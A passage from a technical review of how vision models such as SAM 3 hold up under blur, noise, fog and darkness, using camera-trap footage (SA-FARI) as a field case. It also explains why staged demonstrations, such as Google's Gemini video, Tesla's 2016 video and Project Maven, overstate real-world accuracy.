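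Most people in both collections have bounding boxes with an area between 32² and 96² pixels. For a person 50 pixels tall, the blur length is twice their height in HERIDAL and a third of it in SARD. The blur was therefore much stronger on HERIDAL, although it had the same label in both tests. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not repeat the test with blur lengths scaled to the size of the people, so they leave open whether altitude also matters. They recommend reporting the image size and the usual target size with any score for rain or blur.

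AegisBench reports several other limits. Its images imitate the optical effects of disasters but do not come from real ones. The severity levels run from mild to severe but are not fitted to measurements from real incidents, and the rain levels are not based on any measured quantity. The software applies one corruption at a time, whereas a flood at night combines several. The benchmark covers only two image collections and three detectors, so it can't show how other detectors would perform, and the repeated training runs cover only SARD.

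### SAM 3 under noise, blur and fog

Two methods from 2026 use SAM 3 without further training to assign a class to every pixel, and both were tested on corrupted images. ActiveSAM first estimates which class names apply to an image, then searches in detail only for those. *ActiveSAM* (Tran and Shen, 2026) applied four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity to six datasets of everyday and street images. The table gives mean mIoU for ActiveSAM, for another method built on SAM 3, and for CorrCLIP, which relies on the older image-and-text model CLIP.

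| Method | Clean | Fog | JPEG compression | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveSAM | 65.8 | 62.6 | 58.2 | 54.5 | 48.5 |
| SegEarth-OV3 (SAM 3) | 63.3 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| CorrCLIP | 54.8 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 35.2 | 16.0 |

Under noise, ActiveSAM's relative drop was 26% and CorrCLIP's was 71%, so SAM 3 is a much more robust base than CLIP here. ActiveSAM still lost 25 points under noise on the street scenes of Cityscapes, falling from 73.0 to 47.7, compared with an average loss of 17 points. The good result in fog should be read with caution because ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a random cloud pattern over the photograph, without accounting for how far away objects are.

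*ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight collections of aerial images and gives SAM 3 extra descriptions of each class, such as different kinds of roof for "building". The method had an mIoU of 57.3 on clean images and an average of 54.7 under six corruptions, with the lowest score, 52.4, under Gaussian noise. Each corruption had only one strength, so these scores can't show how strong a corruption must be before the method begins to fail.

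When Song and colleagues ran ActiveSAM on the same collections, it scored 47.9 on clean images and between 48.1 and 50.9 under each of the six corruptions. Corruption should not raise the score every time, so the clean and corrupted runs may have differed in some other way. If they did, ROSE-SAM3's loss of 2.6 points is uncertain too. Neither paper's corruption test used clicks or video, so the results don't show how well SAM 3 follows an object through a degraded clip.

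### The first SAM studies, from 2023

Early tests of the original SAM, which worked on still images, gave mixed results. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to 11,186 images from SAM's own training collection and 200 driving images from the KITTI dataset. SAM received one random point on an object and returned several masks. The researchers kept the one closest to the correct mask, a choice that users could not make as well without the correct mask to compare against.

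They concluded that SAM was robust to most corruptions except blur. On the driving images, mIoU fell by less than 5% in most other cases. But this mIoU averaged the IoU of the object (0.60 on clean images) and that of the background (0.97), so the easy background raised the score. For the smaller half of the objects, the IoU of the object alone fell by more than 30% under blur.

In *Robustness of Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Shan and Zhang added simulated weather to 100 driving images and also kept the best mask for each object. At the highest severity, SAM's mIoU fell from 0.72 on the clean images to 0.62 in fog, 0.50 in snow and 0.44 in rain. In *SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* (2023), SAM lost much of its accuracy on surgical images under most of 18 corruptions. Surgical images look quite different from the photographs SAM trained on, which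 may partly explain the contrast with Huang and colleagues' results.

### From artificial corruption to the field

A model that withstands artificial corruption can be expected to withstand field conditions only if the simulation is realistic, its severity levels match those in the field, bad conditions in the field occur one at a time, and corruption in test video varies over time as it does in nature.

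The realism of these images is often doubtful. The fog in ImageNet-C and in Song and colleagues' test covers near and distant objects alike, so a model can do well on it and still miss distant pedestrians, whom real fog hides first. LiDSeg, whose artificial fog did depend on distance, still did much worse on real foggy streets. The best defense of simulations is that they only have to cause the same errors as the real condition, and testers can check whether they do. Pais and colleagues checked this for darkness and found a close match. Such checks are rare, and the one in AegisBench lacked a daytime control.

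Real footage avoids this problem but almost never has an exact clean counterpart. The main advantage of artificial tests is that they do have one. Simulated dust cuts YOLOv11's recall on SARD from 89% to 6%, for example, and both sets of images show the same 1,097 people in the same poses and at the same size. Neither Mahin and colleagues' two datasets nor ACDC's repeated drives match as closely. The labels in artificial tests also include people whom no annotator could find in the corrupted images.

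Simulated severity is hard to match to field conditions because a level such as "rain 3" is a software setting. Shan and Zhang simulated their weather partly because it is hard to judge from a photograph how heavy the rain was. In their test, SAM's mIoU fell by 18 points between rain levels 2 and 3 but by only 2 points between levels 3 and 4. A developer who doesn't know whether the local rain is closer to level 2 or level 3 can't predict much from the scores.

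When a test states its degradation in physical units, a team that measures light or visibility on site can look up the nearest test level, though rain has no equally simple unit. AegisBench states darkness as a loss of light. Its thickest smoke lets 25% of the light through, compared with 13.5% over 100 m of fog with β = 0.02.

A model can pass separate tests for two conditions and still fail when both occur together. The distant pedestrian from the darkness calculations covers 4 × 10 pixels and wears a coat 5% brighter than the road. At 100 photoelectrons per pixel, the pooled contrast-to-noise ratio is 3. In daylight, at 10,000 photoelectrons per pixel, it is about 32, and fog that lets 37% of the light through reduces it to about 12. In darkness and fog together, it is at most 1.1. A detector that needs a ratio of 2 would miss this pedestrian only when it is both dark and foggy.

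Software can apply several corruptions to the same image, and ELVIS already combines darkness, blur and noise. Pairing AegisBench's nine corruptions at every combination of their three severities would add 324 conditions to each collection, which would require more computing time but no new labels. The order matters because fog is part of the scene and has to be added before the sensor's noise. Testers could leave out the many pairs that would seldom occur, such as dust with heavy rain.

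The hardest thing to imitate is how degradation behaves over time. ImageNet-C and AegisBench score single images, so they don't test whether a tracker would keep an object's identity from frame to frame. Corrupting each frame of a video independently doesn't solve this, because a real raindrop on the lens stays in place and can keep a cyclist hidden, while a simulated drop that jumps to a new place in every frame soon uncovers the cyclist.

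Hendrycks and Dietterich also created a companion test, ImageNet-P, that is closer to video. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes from one frame to the next. In the brightness, snow and blur sequences, each frame slightly alters the previous one, while in the noise sequences, each frame adds new noise to the clean photograph. Because every sequence comes from a single photograph, no object moves against its background.

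Photon noise varies randomly from frame to frame, so simulations are right to generate it afresh each time. Software can also keep a raindrop in place across frames or thicken fog gradually, but a camera's automatic exposure, which reacts to every passing headlight, is harder to reproduce. Wang and colleagues avoided simulating darkness by using their beam splitter to record real dark video with an exactly matching well-lit version. No filter in front of a lens can produce such a pair for rain, or for fog that thickens with distance.

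## Footage from the field: wildlife cameras as a measured case

Field recordings show which conditions a camera meets in use and how they combine. Camera traps are a good source of such recordings because these weatherproof cameras start automatically when something moves in front of them, so nobody chooses the light, the distance or the moment.

Conservation X Labs, Meta and several field organisations released the SA-FARI collection in November 2025. It contains 11,609 camera-trap videos from 741 sites in Central Africa, South America, Central America and southern Europe, recorded between 2014 and 2024. Most cameras were 0.3 to 2 m above the ground, but 2,790 of the videos were filmed in Costa Rican treetops. At night the cameras used an infrared flash. Resolution ranges from 320 × 194 to 2,688 × 1,234 pixels, so an animal that fills 1% of the frame covers about 620 pixels at the lowest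 resolution and 33,000 at the highest.

*The SA-FARI Dataset* describes how SAM 3 drew the first masks and human annotators corrected them. The annotators removed wrong masks, used SAM 2 to improve or add others, and checked that no animal was missing. The finished dataset tracks 16,224 animals from 99 species categories through about 46 hours of video.

The researchers put 10,776 videos from 650 sites into the training set and 833 videos from the other 91 sites into the test set. Keeping the cameras separate matters because a fixed camera records the same background for months, and a model can learn to associate a particular tree stump with deer. They chose the test cameras to cover as many species as possible, so the test set has only 7% of the videos but 83 of the 99 species, including eight that never occur in training. Rare species count for more in this test than they would at a typical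 site, so a model might well do better at a site with three common species.

### SAM 3 with species names

In the main test, a model receives the name of a species and has to outline and follow every animal of that species in a video. For each species present, the researchers also gave the model the names of two absent species, one related and one from a different group.

| Model | cgF1 | pHOTA | Detection part | Association part |
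|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, zero-shot | 14.0 | 48.5 | 28.4 | 83.4 |
| SAM 3 with SA-FARI in its training mix | 39.0 | 63.1 | 47.9 | 83.9 |
| SAM 3 fine-tuned on SA-FARI | 46.9 | 68.1 | 55.4 | 84.6 |

The zero-shot cgF1 of 14.0 is low, although the best competing system scored only 2.6. Adding SA-FARI to the training mix raised it to 39.0, even though these videos made up 2% of the mix. Fine-tuning on SA-FARI alone raised it to 46.9.

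Nearly all of the improvement was in detection. Association was already good and hardly changed, which fits the fine-tuning method, since the researchers trained only the detector and left the tracker unchanged. According to the supplement to *The SA-FARI Dataset*, they also froze the image encoder, so the fine-tuned model computed the same features from each frame as the zero-shot model. Those features already contained the information needed for the extra 33 points. Much of the zero-shot failure therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with the footage rather than from information missing from it.

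It is less clear what was unfamiliar to SAM 3. It may have had trouble detecting an agouti in a grey infrared frame, or it may have detected the animal without identifying it as an agouti. The prompt "animal" could help separate these explanations, but the researchers used it only with the version whose training data included SA-FARI. That version reached a HOTA of 64.4, compared with 45.5 for the best of three trackers that relied on MegaDetector, a widely used animal detector for camera traps. A zero-shot score for the same prompt would have shown how much of the original problem came from the animals' names.

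Because SAM 3 drew the first version of the labels, the test might favour it over other models. The researchers argue that any such advantage would help the zero-shot version at least as much as the fine-tuned one, so it can't explain the gain. They also fine-tuned a different detector, LLMDet, on 10,000 frames, and its average precision rose from 32% to 47%.

### Night videos and small animals

The researchers also scored subsets of the test videos.

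| Test videos | Number | cgF1 | Detection part of pHOTA | Association part of pHOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 833 | 46.9 | 55.4 | 84.6 |
| Night | 598 | 44.1 | 53.2 | 83.1 |
| Large animals | 211 | 63.4 | 72.5 | 91.6 |
| Small animals | 212 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 71.3 |
| Two or more animals | 136 | 45.9 | 54.5 | 85.1 |
| Fast or repeatedly hidden animals | 106 | 36.8 | 51.3 | 75.3 |

The paper's text attributes these figures to the version with SA-FARI in its training mix, but that version scored 39.0 overall. The "All" row matches the fine-tuned model on every score, so the text probably names the wrong version. The rows can still be compared with each other if they all come from the same model.

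Small animals are harder than large ones by 38 points. "Small" here means the quarter of videos in which the animals fill the smallest share of the frame. This subset includes both distant animals and animals of small species. It also mixes resolutions, so the same share of the frame can be a few hundred pixels or many thousands.

The night score is only 2.8 points below the overall score, but this understates the gap between night and day because night videos make up 72% of the test set. If cgF1 were a simple average over videos, the 235 day videos would need a score of about 54 to bring the overall score to 46.9, which would put day about 10 points above night. cgF1 isn't a simple average, so this is a rough estimate. The estimated gap is still far smaller than the gap between small and large animals.

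A day-night gap, even a reliable one, would combine the effect of darkness with differences in the animals being filmed. At night the flash reaches only fairly close animals, and those beyond its range have no labels, so they don't count as misses. The species also differ, because some animals are active only at night. On TETA, a score that combines location, association and class, the model did better at night (61.9) than overall (58.7). Darkness is unlikely to have helped, so the animals in the night videos are probably easier for other reasons.

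The model had also trained on night footage from similar cameras, and a model without that training could do much worse. *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) tested this with camera-trap images of sika deer in Japan. A classifier trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in night infrared images, and one trained on the night images recognised 75% of the deer in daytime images. Using a single species rules out differences between species as a cause of the errors, but the day and night images may also differ in site and camera. The paper gives no figure for a classifier trained and tested on the same kind of light, so the loss due to unfamiliar lighting can't be calculated.

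The SA-FARI scores therefore support only the conclusion that a model trained on infrared footage can work nearly as well at night as by day on animals that the flash reaches. They provide little evidence of how well a model would work on a dark street with no flash.

### What the collection leaves out

Even with field data, people decide which recordings go into a collection. Three of the choices behind SA-FARI could have changed its scores.

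Every SA-FARI video contains an animal, but camera traps also produce many empty recordings because wind or warm air can trigger the cameras. Testing a model with the names of absent species shows whether it mistakes a fox for a dog, but not whether it mistakes a branch for a fox in an empty scene.

Empty videos could raise or lower cgF1. Suppose a model is asked about a species in 100 videos that contain it and 200 that contain only other animals. It returns a mask in 80 of the 100 and, wrongly, in 20 of the 200. The table shows the effect of adding 2,000 empty videos, assuming a pmF1 of 0.6, which empty videos don't affect.

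| Test videos | Share of "present" answers that are right | MCC | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empty videos | 80% | 0.70 | 42 |
| 2,000 empty videos, no false alarms in them | 80% | 0.79 | 47 |
| 2,000 empty videos, false alarms in 5% of them | 40% | 0.54 | 32 |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested DeepFaune-UK, a species classifier that works with MegaDetector, on British camera-trap photographs that included 2,857 empty ones. The system reported an animal in 848 of these, or 30%, and a cat in 188, or 6.6%. Two other systems reported animals in 11% and 7% of the empty photographs. In a sample of 48 of the false alarms, at least five showed a real animal that was missing from the labels, so the true rate is somewhat lower. The test also leaves out many empty recordings, because Fergus excluded sequences labelled as empty and took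 the empty photographs from sequences in which people had recorded an animal.

SA-FARI's annotators excluded animals that were too blurred or indistinct to outline, such as a bird within a flock. This probably raised the scores, since a model would have failed on many of them. It may have raised the night score most, if longer exposures blurred more animals at night. The exclusion is reasonable because a mask around an unrecognisable smear would be a guess. But a user who wants to know how often the system will miss an animal needs those cases counted, even if only as "present, outline unknown".

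Other collections filter their images more heavily. Inoshita and colleagues kept only animals that MegaDetector had found with a confidence of at least 0.5. Their test can measure how often a classifier correctly names a detected deer, but it excludes deer that were too dim to detect.

SA-FARI also reduces every video to 6 frames per second to save annotation work. Most of the originals run at 30, so those lose four out of five frames. The longer interval makes association harder, but it also gives the model fewer frames in which to return a false mask, and the net effect on the scores is unknown. The original videos are published too, so others could measure the effect, though they would have to label the missing frames.

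The frame rate also affects which videos belong to the "fast or repeatedly hidden" subset. An animal counts as fast if its masks in consecutive frames have an average IoU below 0.7. An animal moving sideways falls below that threshold when it moves more than 0.18 of its own width per frame, which at 6 frames per second is about one width per second. At 30 frames per second, the same motion would give an IoU of 0.93, and the animal would not count as fast.

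### The same species at new camera sites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on having trained at the site where it is tested. They used images from 20 camera-trap locations in the American Southwest, all with similar species. They trained models on images from ten of the locations, then tested them on images from the same ten on other days and from nine locations not used in training.

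| Task | Training locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal, whole image | 19.1% wrong | 41.0% wrong |
| Naming the animal, image cropped to it | 8.1% wrong | 19.6% wrong |
| Finding the animal | mAP about 77 | mAP about 71 |

Errors in naming the animals more than doubled at new locations, while detection worsened much less. Cropping the images removed most of the background and roughly halved the naming errors, but the gap between old and new locations remained, so backgrounds can't fully explain it. Lighting, viewing angle and the animals' typical distance from the camera also differ from site to site.

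More training images from the same locations helped little. The classifier correctly named 80.6% of the cropped animals at new locations when trained on a quarter of the images, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap.

Models have improved a great deal since 2018, and Fergus's results suggest that the gap is now smaller but still there. Fergus trained DeepFaune-UK on 28 classes of British wildlife, starting from an existing European classifier. On test images from the training archive, its macro-F1 was 0.99 (macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score per species, then averages the scores). On 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a separate citizen-science project, it was 0.85. Part of this drop is because the first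 test used images already cropped to the animal, while the second also required the system to find it.

Fergus also checked whether the two sets of photographs overlapped and found that 1,039 MammalWeb images were exact copies of images in the training archive. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, then separately examined 1,850 images from contributors with no copies in the archive. Accuracy on these was 90.5%, compared with 88.8% on the full set, so shared sites don't seem to have inflated the result.

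As in the 2018 study, more images of the same kind did not help. DeepFaune-UK did equally well on the MammalWeb photographs when trained on a tenth of the data. Fergus concludes that further labelling helps most when it covers new sites and easily confused species.

A good average can also hide failures on individual species. DeepFaune-UK distinguished red squirrels from grey ones almost perfectly on images from its training sites, but it classified all three red squirrels in the MammalWeb photographs as grey. Three images from a single sequence are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistakes are a concern for anyone building a trap for grey squirrels, which are invasive in Britain, because the law there protects red squirrels.

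SA-FARI has no comparable pair of scores. The fine-tuned model scored 46.9 on cameras it hadn't been trained on, but without a score from the training sites we can't tell how much accuracy it lost on the new cameras. The test cameras also belong to the same collection as the training cameras and cover the same broad regions. Meta's *How Conservation X Labs Is Using Segment Anything Model 3* (2025) describes plans to use SAM 3 to monitor mountain lions in Florida, which is outside those regions.

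New sites also vary widely in difficulty. When Inoshita and colleagues trained classifiers on two of three Japanese regions and tested them on the remaining one, scores for one region were 16 to 27 points below the average of the other two with all four models. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, ran BioCLIP 2, a general species-recognition model, at 546 camera traps without further training, giving it a list of the species found at each one. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. The model's average confidence at a camera was only a moderate guide to its accuracy there, so an ecologist can't tell how accurate it is at a new camera without labelling some of the images.

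## Why demonstration footage overstates capability

People choose or produce demonstration footage to show what a system can do, so it contains mostly successes, however often the system fails elsewhere. A camera trap records whatever sets it off. Without fine-tuning, SAM 3 had a cgF1 of only 14.0 on SA-FARI, a collection of camera-trap footage, but someone could still make an impressive video from the clips it handled well.

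### Four ways to get a clean video

Suppose a company wants a video of its tracker following a cyclist over a street crossing at night. It could film 50 cyclists and publish only the clip in which the tracker did best. The tracker really did produce every bounding box in that clip, but viewers never learn about the other 49.

The company could also rehearse. Its engineers might run the tracker at the same crossing for a week, find where it fails, and then change the confidence threshold, move the camera or give the cyclist a lighter jacket. Even if the published take is unedited and the only one they filmed that day, they have tuned the setup to this crossing, and the tracker may do much worse at another.

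Editing a recording can make a system look more capable than it is. The company might cut the two seconds in which the tracker lost a cyclist, or speed up a slow response so that it looks immediate. Cutting a stretch in which nothing happens is harmless, but a viewer can't tell what a cut removed.

Demonstration footage can hide human help, so viewers credit the system with work that a person did. For example, an engineer might click on a cyclist again whenever the tracker loses them. Clicking is a normal way to use SAM 2, and it misleads viewers only if the video doesn't show the clicks, so that the tracker seems to recover by itself. A single video can combine hidden human help with selection, rehearsal and editing.

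### From "it worked in the video" to "it will work in use"

The step from the video to everyday use depends on five assumptions:

1. The system produced the result from the input shown, without hidden help.
2. Users will get the same system.
3. The clip is typical of how the system performs in that scene.
4. The task in use is no longer, faster or more detailed than the one in the video.
5. The conditions in use resemble those in the video.

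The video alone can't confirm any of them.

### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person draws a picture, makes hand gestures and performs a coin trick, and Gemini seems to follow along and comment aloud in real time. Deseret News (2023) reported that Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The human voice in the video was reading prompts the team had typed. The news summary *Google's Multimodal Challenger* reports that Gemini's replies were also text and that the video left out some of the prompts.

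Google published its own account of the prompts in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). When the team showed Gemini a photograph of a fist, it answered that a person was knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when the team showed it all three hand positions together and typed the hint that it was a game. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, the team typed the starting position and gave two worked examples, each with images of a swap and the ball's new position. Gemini then worked out a third swap correctly. Chen says it sometimes gets the task wrong, especially when somebody swaps two empty cups, but gives no success rate.

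A person had already done part of the perception by choosing still frames that showed the hands and cups at informative moments. A model that processes live video has to find those moments among hundreds of frames, some of them blurred, and keep track of which cup is which as the cups move. Choosing the frames by hand removes most of that association problem.

Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine and Google had stated that it shortened some parts. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, said the video illustrated what products built with the model "could look like", according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). Both statements can be true, but genuine responses show only that Gemini could interpret well-chosen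 pictures with some hints, while most viewers would have concluded that it could follow a live scene.

### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X that appeared to drive itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted it as evidence that "Tesla drives itself", according to *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The video's caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

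Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave a different account of the video in July 2022, when he testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car in the video stopped at a red light and moved off at a green one, which the system could not do at the time, and that the car was not driving itself with technology Tesla had deployed. The video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could have in 2016 (Fortune, 2023). On test runs along the route, the car made mistakes and crashed into a fence.

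Boing Boing (2023) adds that the car followed a predetermined route and that human drivers intervened to take control, but doesn't specify whether they intervened in the published take or only in earlier runs. Even without an intervention, a fixed route is a large advantage. Engineers can learn in advance where every traffic light is and repeat a difficult junction until the car gets through, while a customer's car has to handle junctions that nobody prepared for.

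Musk reportedly told staff that Tesla would present the video as showing what the car would be able to do in the future. But The Drive points out that the opening text refers to Autopilot only in the present tense. This wording encouraged viewers to assume that customers could already buy the system shown.

### Choosing the best take

A company can make a poor system look good by choosing which take to show, even if it doesn't edit the footage or assist the system. Suppose a tracker succeeds in 20% of takes and the takes are independent. The probability that ten takes all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the company has about an 89% chance of getting at least one good take.

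| Success rate per take | One take | At least one success in 10 takes | At least one success in 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A good clip is weak evidence if the viewer doesn't know how many takes were recorded. A viewer might think it equally likely that a tracker succeeds 20% of the time or 90% of the time. If the company recorded one take and it worked, the probability that the tracker's success rate is 90% rises from 50% to 82%. If the company recorded ten takes and published the best, a good clip raises the probability only to 53%, because even a tracker with a 20% success rate would usually produce at least one good clip in ten takes.

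Real takes are not independent. If the tracker fails because the street is too dark, ten more takes in the same light will probably fail too. The company would then film on a brighter street or an hour earlier, selecting scenes instead of takes. Selecting scenes can be even more misleading, because a tracker that works in every take under a street lamp may never work outside the lamp's light.

Demonstration footage can overstate a model's capability even if nobody intends to mislead. If 1,000 people each try a model that succeeds 5% of the time, and only those with a good result post it, about 50 good clips appear online and no bad ones.

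### Ten seconds and one minute

Demonstration clips are usually short, but many uses require tracking for longer. If a tracker has a 1% chance of losing its target in each second, its probability of keeping the target for t seconds is 0.99ᵗ.

| Length of clip | Chance of no loss |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 90% |
| 1 minute | 55% |
| 5 minutes | 5% |
| 10 minutes | 0.2% |

The same tracker can look almost perfect in a ten-second clip and be useless for following a suspect vehicle across a town. An operator who put it back on the target immediately after each loss would have to do so about 36 times an hour.

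Cuts make a tracker's failures harder to notice. A company can record about seven ten-second clips, join the six successful ones, and show a minute of faultless tracking. If it filmed continuous one-minute takes instead, the tracker would lose the target in 45% of them. Footage with a cut every ten seconds gives viewers no evidence that the tracker can follow a target for longer than that.

The constant risk of 1% per second is a simplification, because trackers tend to lose objects at particular moments, such as when a van passes in front of the cyclist or the cyclist rides into shadow. A short clip can avoid these moments, so it may overstate the tracker's reliability by more than in the table. Short clips are also common in formal tests. The AVisT videos of bad weather average 22 seconds, and a tracker with a 1% risk per second would complete 80% of clips of that length without losing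 the object.

### Good conditions and everyday conditions

A company will usually film in good light and clear weather, partly because the video looks better. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 50% of the time in poor ones, and 60% of its use is in poor conditions. Its average accuracy is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%.

The detector fails in 32 of every 100 attempts, and 30 of those failures happen in poor conditions. A video shot in clear weather would show it failing once in 20 attempts, although in use it fails nearly once in three.

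The average depends as much on the site as on the detector. If only 10% of use were in poor conditions, the same detector would average 90.5%, though someone who drove only at night would still get 50%. A buyer therefore needs to know the accuracy in each condition and how much of the time the site spends in it, and a video provides neither. Poor light can easily make up most of a site's operating time. In the SA-FARI test set, for example, 72% of the videos are night videos.

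### An Air Force test with a different camera angle

Viewing angle and the number of targets can also matter, as well as weather and darkness. In Defense One's report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, almost directly overhead. It had performed well in perfect conditions, but Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at "maybe about 25 percent".

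Military Times, which dates the test to 2021, describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which suggests bad weather or a battlefield, though Simpson mentioned neither. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them lowered the accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible because a missile has a different outline from above than from the side. The report doesn't give the number of images or define accuracy, so the 25% is only a rough figure.

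Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence, which remained at 90%. Demonstration videos often print a confidence beside each box, and a viewer may read "missile 0.90" as a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right. On the second sensor's data, such a label would have been wrong about three times in four. Mahin and colleagues, however, found that one detector's confidence stayed realistic at night, even though the detector missed most of the people. A printed confidence is informative only if somebody has compared it with correct answers under the same conditions.

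### Project Maven, from a white dot to Ukraine

Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 by searching drone video for people, vehicles and other objects, and later added satellite images. A demonstration helped start it. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who became Maven's first chief, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

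Maven's software reached troops in Somalia before the end of that year, but they found it so useless that they disconnected it. They later learned to get some benefit from it, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. Early models also mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, Manson recalls in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026).

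One reason the troops gave up was that the software's markings flickered, which would hardly show in a demonstration made of still images. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately. It found an object in one frame and missed it in the next, and the flickering distracted the analysts. A high detection rate doesn't prevent this. At 30 frames per second, a detector that finds a vehicle in 95% of frames misses one or two frames every second, so its box blinks continually.

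The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg, which published a long article by Manson on Maven in 2024. The Kyiv Independent cites Bloomberg as reporting that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60% and fell to 30% in snow. Another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, gives the same 84% and 60% but applies them to "objects" in general.

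These percentages are less precise than they look. Neither summary gives the number of images or specifies whether false alarms counted against the score. The fall from 60% to 30% is evidence that Maven did worse in snow, but there is no snow figure for the soldiers, who may have done worse too, so the gap between Maven and people in snow is unknown.

Manson's 2026 book and the interviews about it also describe performance drops in the Philippines and Ukraine. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. Manson told The Wire China that the objects there were different and the background was largely green instead of desert. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models had trouble with snow, with Russian tanks and with telling intact tanks from those whose turrets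 had been blown off.

After the US military collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models, the scores began to recover. This suggests that unfamiliar data caused much of the loss, as it did for the segmentation network that improved after training on ACDC's snow images. But the vehicles, terrain and weather had all changed at once, so these figures don't show how much of the loss was due to snow.

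Manson also told The Wire China that the team had difficulty measuring accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance, which is hard to reconcile with an exact figure of 84% for soldiers. That figure may come from a later or narrower test, and it would be unwise to treat it as a general measure of human accuracy.

The Ukrainian scores date from 2022, and later models may be much better. But the gap between demonstrations and use has not disappeared. In summer 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Maven models could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the models managed this only sometimes and that automatic target recognition on the drones had not been successful. Part of the trouble was fitting the software to many kinds of drone. Spray on a small boat's only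 lens could also interrupt tracking.

### False alarms outside the frame

A video of a tank shows whether a model can find the tank, but little about what the model would detect over miles of empty countryside. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine.

Suppose analysts search 100 square kilometres that contain 20 tanks, and the model finds 60% of them. At ten false detections per square kilometre, they receive 12 correct detections and 1,000 wrong ones, so about one in 84 is a tank. The two rates come from different reports and may not apply to the same model, but the example shows how a detector that finds most targets can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Analysts can reduce the false alarms by raising the confidence threshold, but they will then miss more tanks.

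The US Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, was an easy case. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes how soldiers and marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on a base in North Carolina. This was a sensible first test of whether the pieces worked together, but it did not test whether the algorithm could find a camouflaged tank at the edge of a wood or ignore farm machinery that resembles a tank.

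### What a demonstration can prove

One real success is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible. In Afghanistan, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to do so. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a selected case, so it doesn't show how often the software would be faster or how often it would mistake other objects for people. But it does establish that software could sometimes notice a person in time when a trained analyst was slow, which is worth knowing before anyone pays for a larger test.

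Selected failures can also mislead. A detector that is right in 99% of 1,000 clips still gets ten wrong, enough to fill a video with embarrassing mistakes. The story of a cloud mistaken for a school bus is memorable but poor evidence of an error rate. Anyone who judged Maven by its first months in Somalia would not have expected every US combatant command to use the system that grew out of it.

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that the armed forces and intelligence agencies are too cautious. She calls computer vision for imagery mature and blames slow adoption on fragmented data, old working habits and purchasing rules that freeze software once it is approved. She considers repeated pilots and demonstrations part of the problem because they seldom lead to regular use.

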